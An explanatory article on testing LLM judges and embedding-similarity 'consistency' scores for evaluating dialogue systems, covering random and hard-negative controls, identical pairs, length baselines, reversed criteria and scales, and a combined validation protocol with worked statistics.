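Invented answers were among the easiest flaws, with a median difficulty of 849. Guessing at an ambiguous question was the hardest, at 1,525. The table gives the formula's estimates of how often three of the judges would solve a typical pair of each type.

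| Judge | Rating | Invented answer | Guess at an ambiguous question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,959 | 99.8% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1,510 | 98% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 762 | 38% | 1% |

The first two judges perform almost equally well on the easier flaw, but Gemini succeeds nearly twice as often on the harder one. A test made only of easy cases would reveal gpt-oss-20b's weakness but give a developer little reason to choose between the other two. The random-selection control has the same limitation, and its cases are probably easier still.

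Tang and colleagues also had the judges score the conversations in a sample of 100 pairs one at a time, from 1 to 10. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the better conversations more than 4 points higher on average, while the three weakest judges had gaps of less than 1 point. For mismatched answers, all three of Krishnappa and colleagues' judges had gaps of about 3 points on a five-point scale. The two studies used different judges and texts, but they suggest that judges differ more in how well they detect subtle flaws than in how well they detect random responses. The judges in RankJudge were told to look for a flaw and classify it, so a judge asked only for an overall score might show a smaller gap.

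#### The writer's advantage

GPT-5.5 ranked second as a judge of conversations it had written. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote them instead, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus rose from 11th to third, while the order of the other 19 judges hardly changed. The researchers call this self-preference, but one model wrote both conversations in each pair, so a general preference for its own text can't explain the result. A model may instead find it easier to recognize flaws that it introduced. Developers who use a model to generate hard negatives should therefore use a different model as the judge.

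Tang and colleagues studied the errors Opus 4.7 made as a judge and wrote four new prompts to address them, but none made it as accurate as the older Opus 4.6 was with the original prompt. They recommend changing the judge model rather than refining the prompt.

### A rubric that favoured the worse hints

A judge can also rank two versions of a system in the wrong order. In *When to Assist and What to Suggest*, Talukder and Haque (2026) studied an assistant that listens to a conversation and gives its wearer hints of one to three words, such as a name they are trying to remember. The assistant normally has a profile of the wearer as its memory. Without the profile, the share of hints that exactly matched the reference fell from 29.5% to 4.7%.

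People also preferred the hints made with memory. Two judge models disagreed when they used a rubric the researchers had reconstructed from the published definitions of an earlier system, LlamaPIE. All scores below are from 1 to 5, but people rated how useful a hint was to the wearer, while the rubric covers nine broader qualities.

| Scorer | With memory | Without memory |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.01 | 3.18 |
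| agnes-2.5-flash | 3.09 | 3.29 |
| deepseek-v4-flash | 3.16 | 3.70 |

The judges' input may explain the reversal. It contained the last 700 characters of the conversation and the hint, but not the profile. A name that makes sense only to someone who knows the wearer could look irrelevant, while a vague hint on the current topic would look safe. The human raters also saw what the wearer said next, which often shows whether a hint was useful. Talukder and Haque didn't test this explanation, but the setup resembles asking a judge to score Mara without telling it about the flood.

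LlamaPIE's original prompt does include the later turns. With agnes-2.5-flash as the judge, scores from this prompt correlated with human ratings at 0.55 and 0.67 for two versions of the assistant. The correlations for the reconstructed rubric were only 0.28 and 0.44, on fewer than 60 hints each. The researchers didn't use the original prompt on the hints made without memory, so it is unclear whether that prompt would have ranked the two versions correctly.

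The human evidence is also limited, because one person supplied 829 of the 1,144 ratings and the study stopped after 32 of the planned 100 conversations. But the 95% confidence interval for the benefit of memory was 0.48 to 1.23 points, and the exact-match results also showed a benefit, so the rubric is much more likely to be wrong than the human raters.

#### A difference that the judge missed

One judge also failed to distinguish two versions of the assistant whose exact-match rates differed by 6.3 percentage points. A paired test, which compares the two versions hint by hint, put the probability of so large a difference arising by chance below 0.1%. The judge's scores were noisy, with a correlation of only 0.67 between two runs on the same hints. It also scored only 200 hints per version, compared with 3,356 for the exact-match rates, so a larger sample might have revealed the difference.

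Exact match can also miss differences that people notice. Exact-match scores showed no difference between using a small and a large model to write the hints, but people rated the large model's hints 0.42 points higher.

### How random responses inflate a correlation

Human ratings can fail to expose a weak judge if the validation set mixes the system's responses with randomly selected ones.

Suppose a judge's scores have a correlation of only 0.30 with human ratings among the system's own responses, and also 0.30 among random ones. Both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 within each group. The system's responses average 2.5 points higher than the random ones, according to both the judge and the people. If w is the share of random responses, the correlation over the combined set is

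r = (ρσ² + w(1 − w)D²) / (σ² + w(1 − w)D²),

where ρ is the correlation within each group, σ is the standard deviation and D is the gap between the groups. With equal groups, this is (0.30 × 0.64 + 0.25 × 6.25) / (0.64 + 0.25 × 6.25), or 0.80.

The judge ranks the system's responses no better than before, but it now appears to agree closely with people. The next table shows the same calculation for other judges and other shares of random responses.

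| Correlation within each group | 10% random | 20% random | 50% random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

With half the responses random, even a judge whose scores are unrelated to human ratings within each group reaches a correlation of 0.71. The mixture also makes judges look more alike, because within-group correlations of 0 and 0.60 become 0.71 and 0.88. Using ranks doesn't solve the problem. If every random response scored below every real one, Spearman's correlation for the judge in the first row would be about 0.75.

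DEB's published results show a similar contrast. On a test set in which half the responses were random, its scores had a correlation of 0.79 with the labels "good" and "random". On responses from five dialogue systems, its Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.52. The two figures come from different data and different kinds of correlation, so random responses may not account for the whole drop. But the second figure is a better estimate of how well DEB would rank a system's responses. A developer who validates a judge on a set that includes random responses should report the correlation for the system's responses separately.

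## Controls that catch what random responses miss

Hard negatives show whether a judge overlooks particular faults, but some weaknesses need other tests. A judge may prefer one of two identical responses, do no better than a rule based on length, or give the same verdict when the criterion is reversed. Randomly selected responses seldom expose these weaknesses.

### Identical pairs

In a null test, a judge has no reason to prefer either response, so any preference is an error. The simplest null test gives a pairwise judge the same response twice. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) calls these false preferences "dark current", after the small current that flows through a light sensor in complete darkness.

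The team's main experiment tested two open-weight judges with two prompts on 102 questions from RewardBench 2, 17 from each of six categories. For each question, the judge compared the better answer with an exact copy of itself and, separately, with a worse answer of similar length. With the neutral prompt, the judge was supposed to pick the better answer, or a tie if the two were about equally good. With the strict prompt, it was supposed to pick a winner only if the difference was large enough to matter in practice.

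The team set two requirements in advance. A judge had to prefer one of two identical answers less than 5% of the time, and it had to choose the better of two different answers at least 75% of the time, with ties counted as misses. The 95% confidence bound had to meet each requirement, not just the observed rate.

| Judge | Prompt | Preferences between identical answers | Better answer chosen | Lower bound |
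|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | Neutral | 0 of 102 | 0.824 | 0.779 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Strict | 0 of 102 | 0.588 | 0.539 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | Neutral | 0 of 102 | 0.873 | 0.833 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | Strict | 0 of 102 | 0.794 | 0.745 |

When the two answers were identical, neither judge preferred one over the other. Zero errors in 102 trials gives a 95% upper bound on the error rate of 1 − 0.05^(1/102), or 2.9%, which meets the 5% requirement. But with the strict prompt, both judges fell short of the 0.75 threshold for usefulness. Qwen2.5 missed it by a wide margin, while Qwen3.6 missed it by only 0.005, which is too little to show that it is useless.

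A judge that always answered "tie" would be right on every identical pair and wrong whenever one answer was better, so results on the two kinds of pair can diverge. Over 204 comparisons between a better and a worse answer, the strict prompt raised Qwen2.5's ties from 1 to 67 and reduced the times it chose the worse answer from 35 to 16. Qwen3.6 gained nothing from the strict prompt on these comparisons, since its ties rose from 3 to 14 and its choices of the worse answer from 23 to 28.

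Whether Qwen2.5 is better with the strict prompt depends on the penalty for a tie, which Usami and colleagues recommend making explicit. Suppose a wrong choice has a penalty of 1 and a tie has a penalty of t. The neutral prompt's total penalty is then 35 + t, and the strict prompt's is 17 + 67t if its one unreadable verdict counts as wrong. The strict prompt has the lower total only when t is below about 0.27. A developer who must show the player one of the two responses would probably set t higher than that.

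A useful judge can also fall short on identical pairs. Usami and colleagues ran the same questions on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Its lower bound for usefulness with the neutral prompt was 0.853, but it preferred one of two identical answers in 2 of 102 trials. The observed rate is 2%, but the upper bound is 6.0%, so there isn't enough evidence to show that the true rate is below 5%.

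### A ladder of quality gaps

An earlier, smaller experiment in the same paper varied how much better one answer was than the other. Each of ten tasks had five required elements. Each step up a ladder of answers added one element, so an answer on the third step contained the first three. The judges also compared differently worded answers with the same elements. The table gives the results with the neutral prompt.

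| Judge | Preference between identical answers | Preference between answers with the same elements | Better answer chosen, one element apart | Better answer chosen, five apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 100% | 61% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0% | 26% | 94% | 100% |

All three judges were perfect on identical answers and on the largest gap, so those two tests alone could not distinguish them. At a step between the two, in 58 of 60 pairs with the same elements, Llama chose the same position in both orders. This is a severe position bias that did not show up on identical answers.

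A judge that prefers one of two such answers isn't necessarily wrong, because one may be better written, and nobody asked people whether the answers were equally good. But a judge that chooses the same position in both orders is inconsistent, whether or not the answers are equally good.

The ladder also shows a drawback of a strict prompt. With Qwen2.5 32B, the strict prompt reduced preferences between answers with the same elements from 26% to zero, but the judge then detected a missing element only 50% of the time.

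Blank text needs its own row in the results. Llama 3.1 8B called a tie on all 40 pairs of identical ordinary texts, but it picked a winner in all 80 comparisons of two empty or whitespace-only texts. Combining the two sets gives an error rate of 67%, which hides this difference.

Overall figures can hide a weak category too. In another test, with 485 questions and a different Qwen model, the strict prompt led to the better answer in 79.7% of comparisons and passed both requirements. On questions that test precise instruction following, the share was 37.7%. A judge of Mara's dialogue could likewise do well on average but badly on responses that depend on the game state.

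Few pairs of different dialogue responses are certain to be equally good. Usami and colleagues solved this problem for computer code by writing pairs of short programs that gave the same output for every allowed input. Three newer judges called all 96 pairs a tie in both orders, and all three also passed the usefulness bar when one of the programs was faulty. A judge can therefore recognize equally good answers and still detect worse ones, although the programs in this test were simple.

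### Content-blind baselines

A judge's accuracy means little unless a developer knows how accurate a rule that ignores meaning would be. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2026) compares four open-weight models with rules based only on length.

The first collection contains 1,636 recorded conversations between strangers, who then answered survey questions about how well the conversation went. The judges had to pick the more successful of two conversations. In the second collection, callers booked or changed a flight with an AI system or a human agent, and other people compared the calls. The table shows the best result any judge achieved, with its most favourable prompt.

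| What the judge compares | Content-blind rule | Rule's accuracy | Best judge | Human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very successful and very unsuccessful chats | Choose the longer transcript | 83.2% | 94.3% | |
| Ordinary chats | Choose the longer transcript | 61.3% | 66.4% | |
| Flight calls: was the task done? | Choose the shorter call | 65.0% | 64.7% | 84.2% |
| Flight calls: did the agent sound human? | Choose the shorter call | 60.4% | 67.2% | 86.7% |

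An accuracy of 94.3% looks excellent compared with the 50% expected from guessing, but much less so compared with 83.2%. For ordinary chats, the best judge led by about five percentage points. No judge beat the length rule at deciding whether the caller's task was done. People agreed with each other far more often, so better judgments were possible.

Length may be a fair clue, since people who enjoy a conversation may talk for longer. The comparison shows only how accurate a judge can be without understanding the conversation. The better chats were longer and the better booking calls were shorter, so developers should test both rules. These judges had at most about 30 billion parameters and assessed whole conversations, so the results provide little evidence of how well a frontier model would score one response.

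Balanced test data can make answer length useless for picking the correct answer. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined 181 JudgeBench pairs whose answers differed noticeably in length. The longer answer was correct in 49.7% of them, but OpenAI's GPT-6 chose correctly in about 92%, which it could not have done by length alone.

A judge that ignores length may still fail to recognize correct answers. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested CLM, an openly available model for choosing between options. CLM picked the longer response in 47.6% of all pairs and in 45.3% of those where the shorter one was correct. A judge that recognized correct answers would have picked the longer response much less often in those pairs. A conventional LLM judge's rate fell from 55.9% to 34.2%. CLM would pass a test for length bias because almost nothing affected its choices.

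Closed questions need a baseline that uses the question but not the response. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier to predict a judge's yes-or-no verdicts from the criterion alone. The classifier beat chance on medical conversations and on research questions. The judge may still have read every response, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. If few responses meet "uses the game state precisely", a rule that always answers "no" will agree with most correct verdicts.

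### Constant answers

In 2024, researchers found that a fixed, irrelevant text could top automatic leaderboards that rely on LLM judges. A developer can check for the same weakness by submitting the same stock line, such as "These are strange times, traveller," in every context. Unlike a random response, this line doesn't mention anything that obviously belongs to another conversation. If it scores about as well as the system's own responses, their scores are not evidence of quality.

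A judge can also give the same verdict on every item. One judge in *CLM-as-a-Judge* was 58.1% accurate on a benchmark, which appears slightly better than guessing. It had chosen the first option every time, and the first option was correct in 58.1% of the items. Counting how often a judge gives each verdict reveals this.

### Reversed criteria

A judge that applies its criterion should change its score when the criterion is reversed. *APM* (Spohn, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) used this test to choose a judge for a benchmark of how well chatbots adapt their style to individual users. The benchmark covers ten qualities, such as "persuasive", "casual" and "gentle". Each candidate judge scored the same responses from 1 to 10 for how well they showed a quality (s⁺) and how well they avoided it (s⁻).

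If a response gets 3 for being persuasive, it should get about 8 for avoiding persuasion, so the two scores, s⁺ and s⁻, should add up to 11. The team measured the average size of s⁺ + s⁻ − 11, which should be near 0, and the correlation between s⁺ and s⁻, which should be near −1. Both measures are necessary because a judge that always gave 5 for following a quality and 6 for avoiding it would get a perfect sum, even though its scores never varied with the response.

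Spohn and colleagues chose gpt-oss-120b as the judge, which did well on both measures and ran faster than the two Qwen models with similar results. They then showed that a single question about personalization was unreliable even with this judge. They told a chatbot to write as if it knew the user well, but gave it no information about the user. The judge's average personalization score rose from 1.90 to 8.89, while its overall quality score fell from 8.06 to 6.46.

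Randomly reversing the criteria removes this advantage. For each quality, the team kept the judge's score s or replaced it with 11 − s, with equal probability. The expected result is

½s + ½(11 − s) = 5.5,

whatever s is. Averaged over the ten qualities, the chatbot that only pretended to know the user got 5.42, compared with 5.52 without the pretence. In the full benchmark, a chatbot can beat the neutral score only by working out what the particular user prefers.

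This cancellation suits matters of taste, where some users want gentle responses and others want blunt ones, but not accuracy, because no player wants Mara to contradict the game. Developers can still check that the two accuracy scores add up to 11, but two wrong scores can pass that check. For example, a judge that fails to account for the flood might give Mara's contradictory response 9 for fitting the game state and 2 for conflicting with it.

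When a yes-or-no criterion is reversed, the judge's verdict should flip. Bagaria and colleagues reversed criteria that doctors had written for medical conversations and left the responses unchanged. Their judge, the small model Qwen2.5 7B, changed its verdict for only 16.8% of one chatbot's responses and 32.2% of another's. When they kept the criterion and replaced a response written to meet it with one written to violate it, the verdict changed as expected in 37.7% of 493 pairs.

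These rates are very low, but the judge may not be the only cause. Another small model wrote the reversed criteria and the paired responses, and some were probably not true opposites. A response can also fail both versions of a criterion. For example, a response that never mentions a dose fails both "recommends the right dose" and "advises against the right dose."

In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept the criteria and reversed only the numbering, so that on a five-point scale 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor. Subtracting each reversed score from 6 should give the original score. On a set of summaries, it did so 80.8% of the time for Gemma 4 31B and 81.9% for GPT-5.4, which makes the two judges look about equally steady.

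When the team ran the original scale a second time, Gemma repeated its score for 97.7% of the summaries and GPT-5.4 for 86.2%. Reversing the scale therefore lowered agreement by about 17 percentage points for Gemma but only about 4 for GPT-5.4, so most of GPT-5.4's changes were ordinary variation between runs.

In 34 of 35 combinations of seven judges and five test sets, agreement was lower with the reversed scale than on a plain repeat, and in 30 it was lower by more than two percentage points. This measure counts a one-point change the same as a complete reversal, so it doesn't show how much the scores moved. Kim and colleagues suggest averaging the original and converted scores, which makes the result less dependent on scale direction. Any test of this kind on a pointwise judge needs a plain repeat, because without one a developer can't separate the effect of a change from random variation.

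### Known severe failures

A developer who makes a judge more lenient to avoid false alarms needs to know that it still catches the worst responses. MagicSchool's 21 deployed evaluators each look for one kind of failure, such as harmful content, excessive praise or a math error. MagicSchool staff tested them on 2,482 varied cases and on 570 severe failures written for the test, 12 to 79 per evaluator. People reviewed every severe case and discarded the borderline ones. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, by Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, reports the results before and after changes to the rubrics, judge models and number of runs.

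| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags on the 2,482 varied cases | 4,002 | 88 |
| Correct flags | 24 (0.6%) | 43 (48.9%) |
| Severe failures caught by the median evaluator | 100% | 100% |
| Severe failures caught by the weakest evaluator | 73.3% | 100% |

Flag precision (the share of flags that are correct) could not by itself have justified the changes, because an evaluator that raised one correct flag and missed everything else would have a precision of 100%. Requiring several runs to agree also risks more missed failures. If each run independently missed a severe failure 5% of the time, a panel of five that must all agree would miss it 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵). The severe cases showed that the agreement rule was not causing many such misses.

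Catching every severe case is limited evidence when there are few of them. For an evaluator that caught all 12 of its severe cases, the 95% interval for the true capture rate extends down to 73.5%, and for one that caught all 79, it extends down to 95.4%. The severe cases were deliberately obvious, so they don't show how many moderate failures the evaluators miss. The staff also adjusted the evaluators on the same 2,482 cases they used to report results, and reviewed the flags more thoroughly after the changes than before. The improvement in precision is too large for these problems to fully explain, but it may be smaller on new cases.

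Many of these evaluators see only the response, without the user's message or the earlier turns, so they would fail a random-selection control. That is harmless for an evaluator that looks for cut-off text, but it would be a serious problem for one that checks whether Mara answered the player.

### What each control rules out

| Control | What a pass makes unlikely | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
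| Mismatched responses | The judge ignores the context | Faults in responses that fit the topic |
| Hard negatives | The judge misses the faults tested | Faults outside the test set |
| Identical pairs | The judge invents preferences when nothing differs | Whether it notices real differences, and position bias between different responses |
| Quality ladder | The judge misses gaps of the size tested | Qualities that the checklist omits |
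| Content-blind baselines | A known simple rule explains the accuracy | Shortcuts that nobody tried |
| Constant response | One stock line can earn a good score | Faults in responses written for the context |
| Reversed criteria | The score is independent of the criterion | Consistent mistakes about the facts |
| Reversed scale | The score depends on which end is numbered 1 | Whether the score is right |
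| Known severe failures | The judge misses many obvious failures | Subtle failures and false alarms |

### A combined protocol for 200 contexts

DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, give an example of how to combine such checks. They attached an explicit decision rule to each stage of their procedure and ran it on 200 held-out scenarios for an AI dental hygiene coach. It uncovered truncated responses and cases where one judge warned of invented facts but no other judge supported the warning. They have not yet carried out the last stage, a comparison with experts, and they say the earlier stages cannot establish accuracy.

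A dialogue team with 200 contexts and a judge that scores from 1 to 10 could use 50 contexts to adjust the prompt and keep 150 for the following test. The thresholds are suggestions, and the team should set its own before seeing any results.

1. Write one good response for each of the 150 contexts. Make a copy with a single fault that the system has actually produced, using three kinds of fault in 50 contexts each. Keep the lengths similar, and have a second person check both versions.
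2. Score the good responses twice (300 calls). Every output should contain a valid score, and the scores should not be nearly all the same. Record how often the two runs agree.
3. Move the good responses to other contexts, remove accidental fits and score them (150 calls). If AUC is below 0.95, first check that the program is passing the right context to the judge.
4. Score the faulty copies (150 calls). For each kind of fault, the good response should win at least 80% of the time. If it wins 45 of 50 comparisons, the share is 90%, with a 95% interval of about 79% to 96%.
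5. Apply content-blind rules to the same pairs, such as choosing the longer response, the shorter one, or the one that shares more words with the player's line. The judge should clearly beat the best of them.
6. Reverse the main criterion for both versions in 50 contexts (100 calls). The faulty copy should now usually score higher.
7. Score one stock line in 50 contexts and 30 severe failures (80 calls). The stock line should rarely reach the pass mark, and every severe failure should fall below it. With no misses in 30, the true miss rate could still be as high as 9.5%.
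8. Have three people rate 100 of the system's own responses, then score these with the judge (100 calls). Calculate the correlation on these responses alone.

The test takes 880 judge calls, so most of the effort is the human work in steps 1 and 8. A team with a pairwise judge should add 150 pairs of identical responses. If the judge produces no false preferences on these pairs, the upper bound on its false-preference rate is 2.0%.

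A single failed check is a reason to investigate the judge before rejecting it. If a sound judge had a 5% chance of failing each of seven independent checks, it would fail at least one about 30% of the time.

The team should keep the test responses and repeat steps 2 to 7 whenever the judge model changes. At MagicSchool, a vendor's upgrade to one judge model cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day. The staff had to investigate before they knew that the drop came from the judge and not the product.

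## Embedding-based consistency measures beside the judge

Some developers support a judge's scores with a cheaper automatic measure, often called a consistency score, which compares the embedding of the response with that of another text. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, produced by a model trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings.

### Cosine similarity

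Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose a model gives Mara's apt response the list (4, 3), her contradictory response (3, 4) and her mismatched response (−3, 4). Each list can be drawn as an arrow from the origin, and cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows point in the same direction:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) / (|a| × |b|),

where |a| is the length of the arrow, √(a₁² + a₂²). All three arrows have a length of 5. The similarity between the apt and contradictory responses is (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96, and between the apt and mismatched ones it is (−12 + 12) / 25 = 0. The highest possible value is 1 and the lowest is −1.

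What counts as similar depends on how the embedding model was trained. A model trained to put paraphrases close together will not necessarily put a question close to its correct answer (*Choosing a Text Embedding Model*, 2026).

### Four measures with one name

"Consistency" can refer to at least four comparisons.

| Response compared with | What a high value suggests | What else can raise it |
|---|---|---|
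| Its context | The response stays on topic | Repeating the player's words |
| A reference | It resembles a known good response | A bland reference that many bland responses resemble |
| The persona or the speaker's earlier turns | The character mentions the same things or talks the same way | Reciting the persona, or repeating old lines |
| Other responses sampled for the same context | The system responds in much the same way each time | Giving the same dull or wrong response every time |

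If Mara repeats the player's question, her response has a similarity of 1 to that question. If her system writes the contradictory response in all five samples, the similarity between samples is also 1. A developer who reports "consistency" should therefore say which two texts are being compared.

### A contradiction, a change of subject and a paraphrase

Suppose the player who asks about the north road is wounded, and Mara says, "Sit down first. You're bleeding." This is a good response, but it would probably have low similarity to the question and to a reference about the bridge. The contradictory response would have high similarity to both, and would also be close to an earlier turn in which Mara described the bridge's destruction.

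Contradictory sentences can have very similar embeddings. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with its own negation. One widely used model, bge-large-en-v1.5, gave a similarity of 0.89 for the paraphrase and 0.94 for the negation. Eight of the nine models tested scored the negation higher, and the ninth scored both at 0.95. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two long sentences that differed by only two words had a similarity of 0.96, and negating one of them raised it to 0.98.

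Cao also ran a larger test with sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 1. For pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8, the models placed the first sentence closer to its own negation than to its partner about 52% of the time. For pairs rated above 0.8, they placed it closer to its partner 77% of the time. The models therefore treat a negation roughly like a sentence with a similar meaning but some important differences.

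One reason is that negating a sentence keeps nearly all its words, while paraphrasing replaces many of them. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) found that reversing a statement changed the embedding less than restating it in 180 of 180 comparisons. When the study matched the amount of shared wording, reversal changed the embedding more in 29 of 36 comparisons. Embeddings do contain information about negation, but shared words usually outweigh it, so embeddings are little help in detecting dialogue that contradicts the game using the game's own words.

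Small errors in computer code are just as hard to detect. *ExecRetrieval* (2026) compared each program description with a correct program and two slightly broken versions of it. At least one broken version scored above the correct one for 66.8% of descriptions with Gemini Embedding 2 and 78.4% with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Random scores would produce this result 67% of the time, so these figures don't show a preference for broken code. The median gap was only 0.002, so the scores barely distinguished the programs.

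People also introduce new content in conversation more often than similarity measures allow for. *EVAL4SIM* (Bao and Wang, 2026) used a classifier to label whether each turn followed logically from the previous one, contradicted it or did neither. In PersonaChat, a collection of conversations between crowdworkers playing short written personas, 79.6% of turns did neither. These turns include new information as well as changes of subject, so the figure doesn't measure embedding similarity, but it does show that people seldom restate what they have just heard.

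Embeddings work best on paraphrases. "The bridge washed away overnight, so take the mill path" should score well against the apt response, although its BLEU-2 score would be low. But "Only if you can swim" is a different answer rather than a paraphrase. *DRE* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example with BERTScore, which uses embeddings to match each word in one text with the closest word in the other. Someone asks for a favourite season, and the reference praises autumn. On a scale from 0 to 5, the rescaled BERTScore was 5.0 for a copy of the reference and 3.8 for an equally good answer about winter.

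### Why 0.8 has no fixed meaning

*What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) shows why developers can't rely on a similarity above 0.8 to identify consistent responses. Tacheny compared six embedding models on 1,379 sentence pairs. People had rated 24.5% of the pairs at 0.8 or higher on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the results for four of the models.

| Embedding model | Spearman correlation with people | Pairs with a cosine of at least 0.8 | Share of those that people also rated at least 0.8 |
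|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet | 0.813 | 17.5% | 73.4% |
| bge-base | 0.859 | 41.8% | 52.3% |
| e5-base | 0.864 | 82.6% | 29.6% |
| gte-base | 0.854 | 84.5% | 29.0% |

The models ranked the pairs about equally well, with e5-base correlating best with human ratings. But at a cut-off of 0.8, e5-base would appear to accept far too many pairs. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.763 with one model and 0.189 with another.

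The values differ because training packs a model's embeddings into a narrow range of directions, so even unrelated texts get fairly high similarities. The width and position of that range vary between models. According to the model card for BAAI's *bge-large-en-v1.5*, scores from the original BGE models lie between about 0.6 and 1, so a score above 0.5 doesn't mean that two sentences are similar. Version 1.5 is meant to reduce this problem. In *Automated Motif Indexing on the Arabian Nights* (2026), the midpoint between the average similarities of matching and non-matching examples was 0.25 for one model and 0.77 for another.

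Tacheny's remedy is to fit a curve that converts each model's cosine s into a human rating. One version is

g(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × s + b))),

where a and b are chosen to match pairs that people have rated. The curve always rises, so it changes the values but not their order. After this correction, at least 80% of the pairs above a cut-off of 0.8 were truly similar with every model. But when he applied the same curves to two other collections of ratings, the corrected values were too low. A developer therefore needs human ratings of similar material, and even then the result is an estimate of similarity, which may not match quality.

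### A floor and a ceiling

A simpler way to interpret a similarity is to compare it with the values for unrelated texts and for paraphrases. Suppose random pairs average 0.70, paraphrases average 0.92 and the system's responses average 0.82 against their references. The system's position between the floor and the ceiling is

(0.82 − 0.70) / (0.92 − 0.70) = 0.55.

It lies 55% of the way up, which is a much less impressive result than 0.82 appears to be.

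*BERTScore* (2019) includes this kind of correction. Its floor, b, is the average score for a million pairs of random sentences from the web, and its ceiling is 1. The corrected score is (R − b) / (1 − b), where R is the original score. With a floor of 0.70, an original score of 0.82 becomes 0.40. The correction makes scores easier to read, but it doesn't change the ranking of systems or the correlation with human ratings.

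The floor should come from the same kind of text as the system's responses. Lines from one fantasy game often mention the same things, such as inns, roads and swords, so they resemble each other more than random web sentences do. If shuffling the responses within Mara's game gave an average of 0.76, the system in the example would be only 38% of the way up from the floor. An evaluation that already includes a random-selection control can reuse its shuffled responses to calculate this floor.

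The right ceiling for a similarity score depends on what the response is compared with. Paraphrases of the reference set a suitable ceiling for similarity to the reference. But a good response doesn't paraphrase the question, so for similarity to the context, the average score of human-written responses is a better target. A system that exceeds that average may just be repeating the player.

Mishra, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSec-RAN*, show what can happen without a floor. Their system answers questions about the security of mobile networks. An LLM judge gave its answers an average of 0.713, and their average cosine similarity to the references was 0.859. The team converted the cosine to a scale from 0 to 1 by adding 1 and halving the result, which gave 0.929. They then combined the two:

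0.7 × 0.713 + 0.3 × 0.929 = 0.778.

This conversion treats −1 as the floor, but unrelated texts almost never have a similarity that low. If random pairs of answers in this field averaged 0.70, rescaling with 0.70 as the floor would turn 0.859 into 0.53, and the combined score would be 0.66. The similarity measure would then lower the judge's score instead of raising it.

### Finding a speaker from a persona

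Bao and Wang's EVAL4SIM assesses simulated conversations by how closely they match human ones, rather than by raw similarity values. A simulator can therefore lose points for expressing its persona too strongly as well as too weakly. For example, a character who begins every line with "As an innkeeper" would be easy to identify but sound unnatural.

The first test uses embeddings to rank conversations by their similarity to a persona description. The persona took part in one of these conversations, and up to 1,000 others serve as alternatives. The score is 1 divided by the rank of the right conversation, so second place scores 1/2. For the human conversations in PersonaChat, the average score was close to 1 with very few alternatives and fell to roughly 0.35 with 1,000. Random ranking with 1,000 alternatives would average about 0.007.

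Simulated conversations from Gemma 3 12B matched the human results most closely, scoring 0.983 out of 1. Two older synthetic datasets matched them least, at 0.811 and 0.837. But the search mostly measures whether the persona's subjects come up. A speaker who said "I have never owned a turtle" would contradict one PersonaChat persona's line, "I have a turtle named Timothy," but the search would probably still find that speaker easily.

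The second test checks whether two samples of text come from the same speaker. It counts runs of four characters and compares the counts with cosine similarity, so it uses spelling and phrasing rather than neural embeddings. It seems to have failed. Its AUC was 0.442 on the human conversations, slightly worse than guessing, and 0.071 on those from Gemma 3 1B, which is low enough to suggest that the scores were systematically reversed.

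Half the pairs in this test came from the same speaker, so a program that always answered "same" would have an accuracy of 0.5 and an F1 score of 0.667. F1 combines precision and the share of true matches found. The human conversations and nine of the ten simulated sets had almost exactly these values, so matching the human level on this test is not evidence that a character has a stable voice.

The framework's third measure, which uses the classifier that labels how turns relate, shows the danger of maximizing a consistency score. One synthetic dataset scored 0.828 for naturalness, compared with 0.729 for the human conversations. Its turns followed logically from the previous ones 45.8% of the time, compared with 15.7% for people, and Bao and Wang rated it the least human of the ten datasets.

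### A judge in place of a similarity measure

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, chose an LLM judge because they thought similarity measures might miss subtle contradictions. Their judge, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, gives yes-or-no verdicts that feed into three measures:

- **Prompt-to-line consistency** is the share of a speaker's lines that fit the persona and the task.
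- **Line-to-line consistency** is the share of lines, after the first, that contradict none of the speaker's earlier lines.
- **Question-and-answer consistency** tests whether questions about the persona get the same answers from the conversation as from the original description.

The line-to-line measure is usefully strict. If a speaker has ten lines and the last contradicts the first, eight of the nine later lines are consistent, so the score is 0.89. Averaging over all 45 pairs of lines would give 0.98, and averaging the pairs' cosine similarities might not reveal the contradiction.

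The researchers compared the judge with human ratings of conversation excerpts, but their paper gives two conflicting sets of results. The text reports a kappa of 0.400 between the judge and people and 0.063 between people, while the tables show 0.552 and 0.303. In both sets, the judge agreed with people more than they agreed with each other, though the low human agreement makes this a weak standard. The researchers didn't compare a similarity measure with the human ratings, so the results don't show how much worse one would have done.

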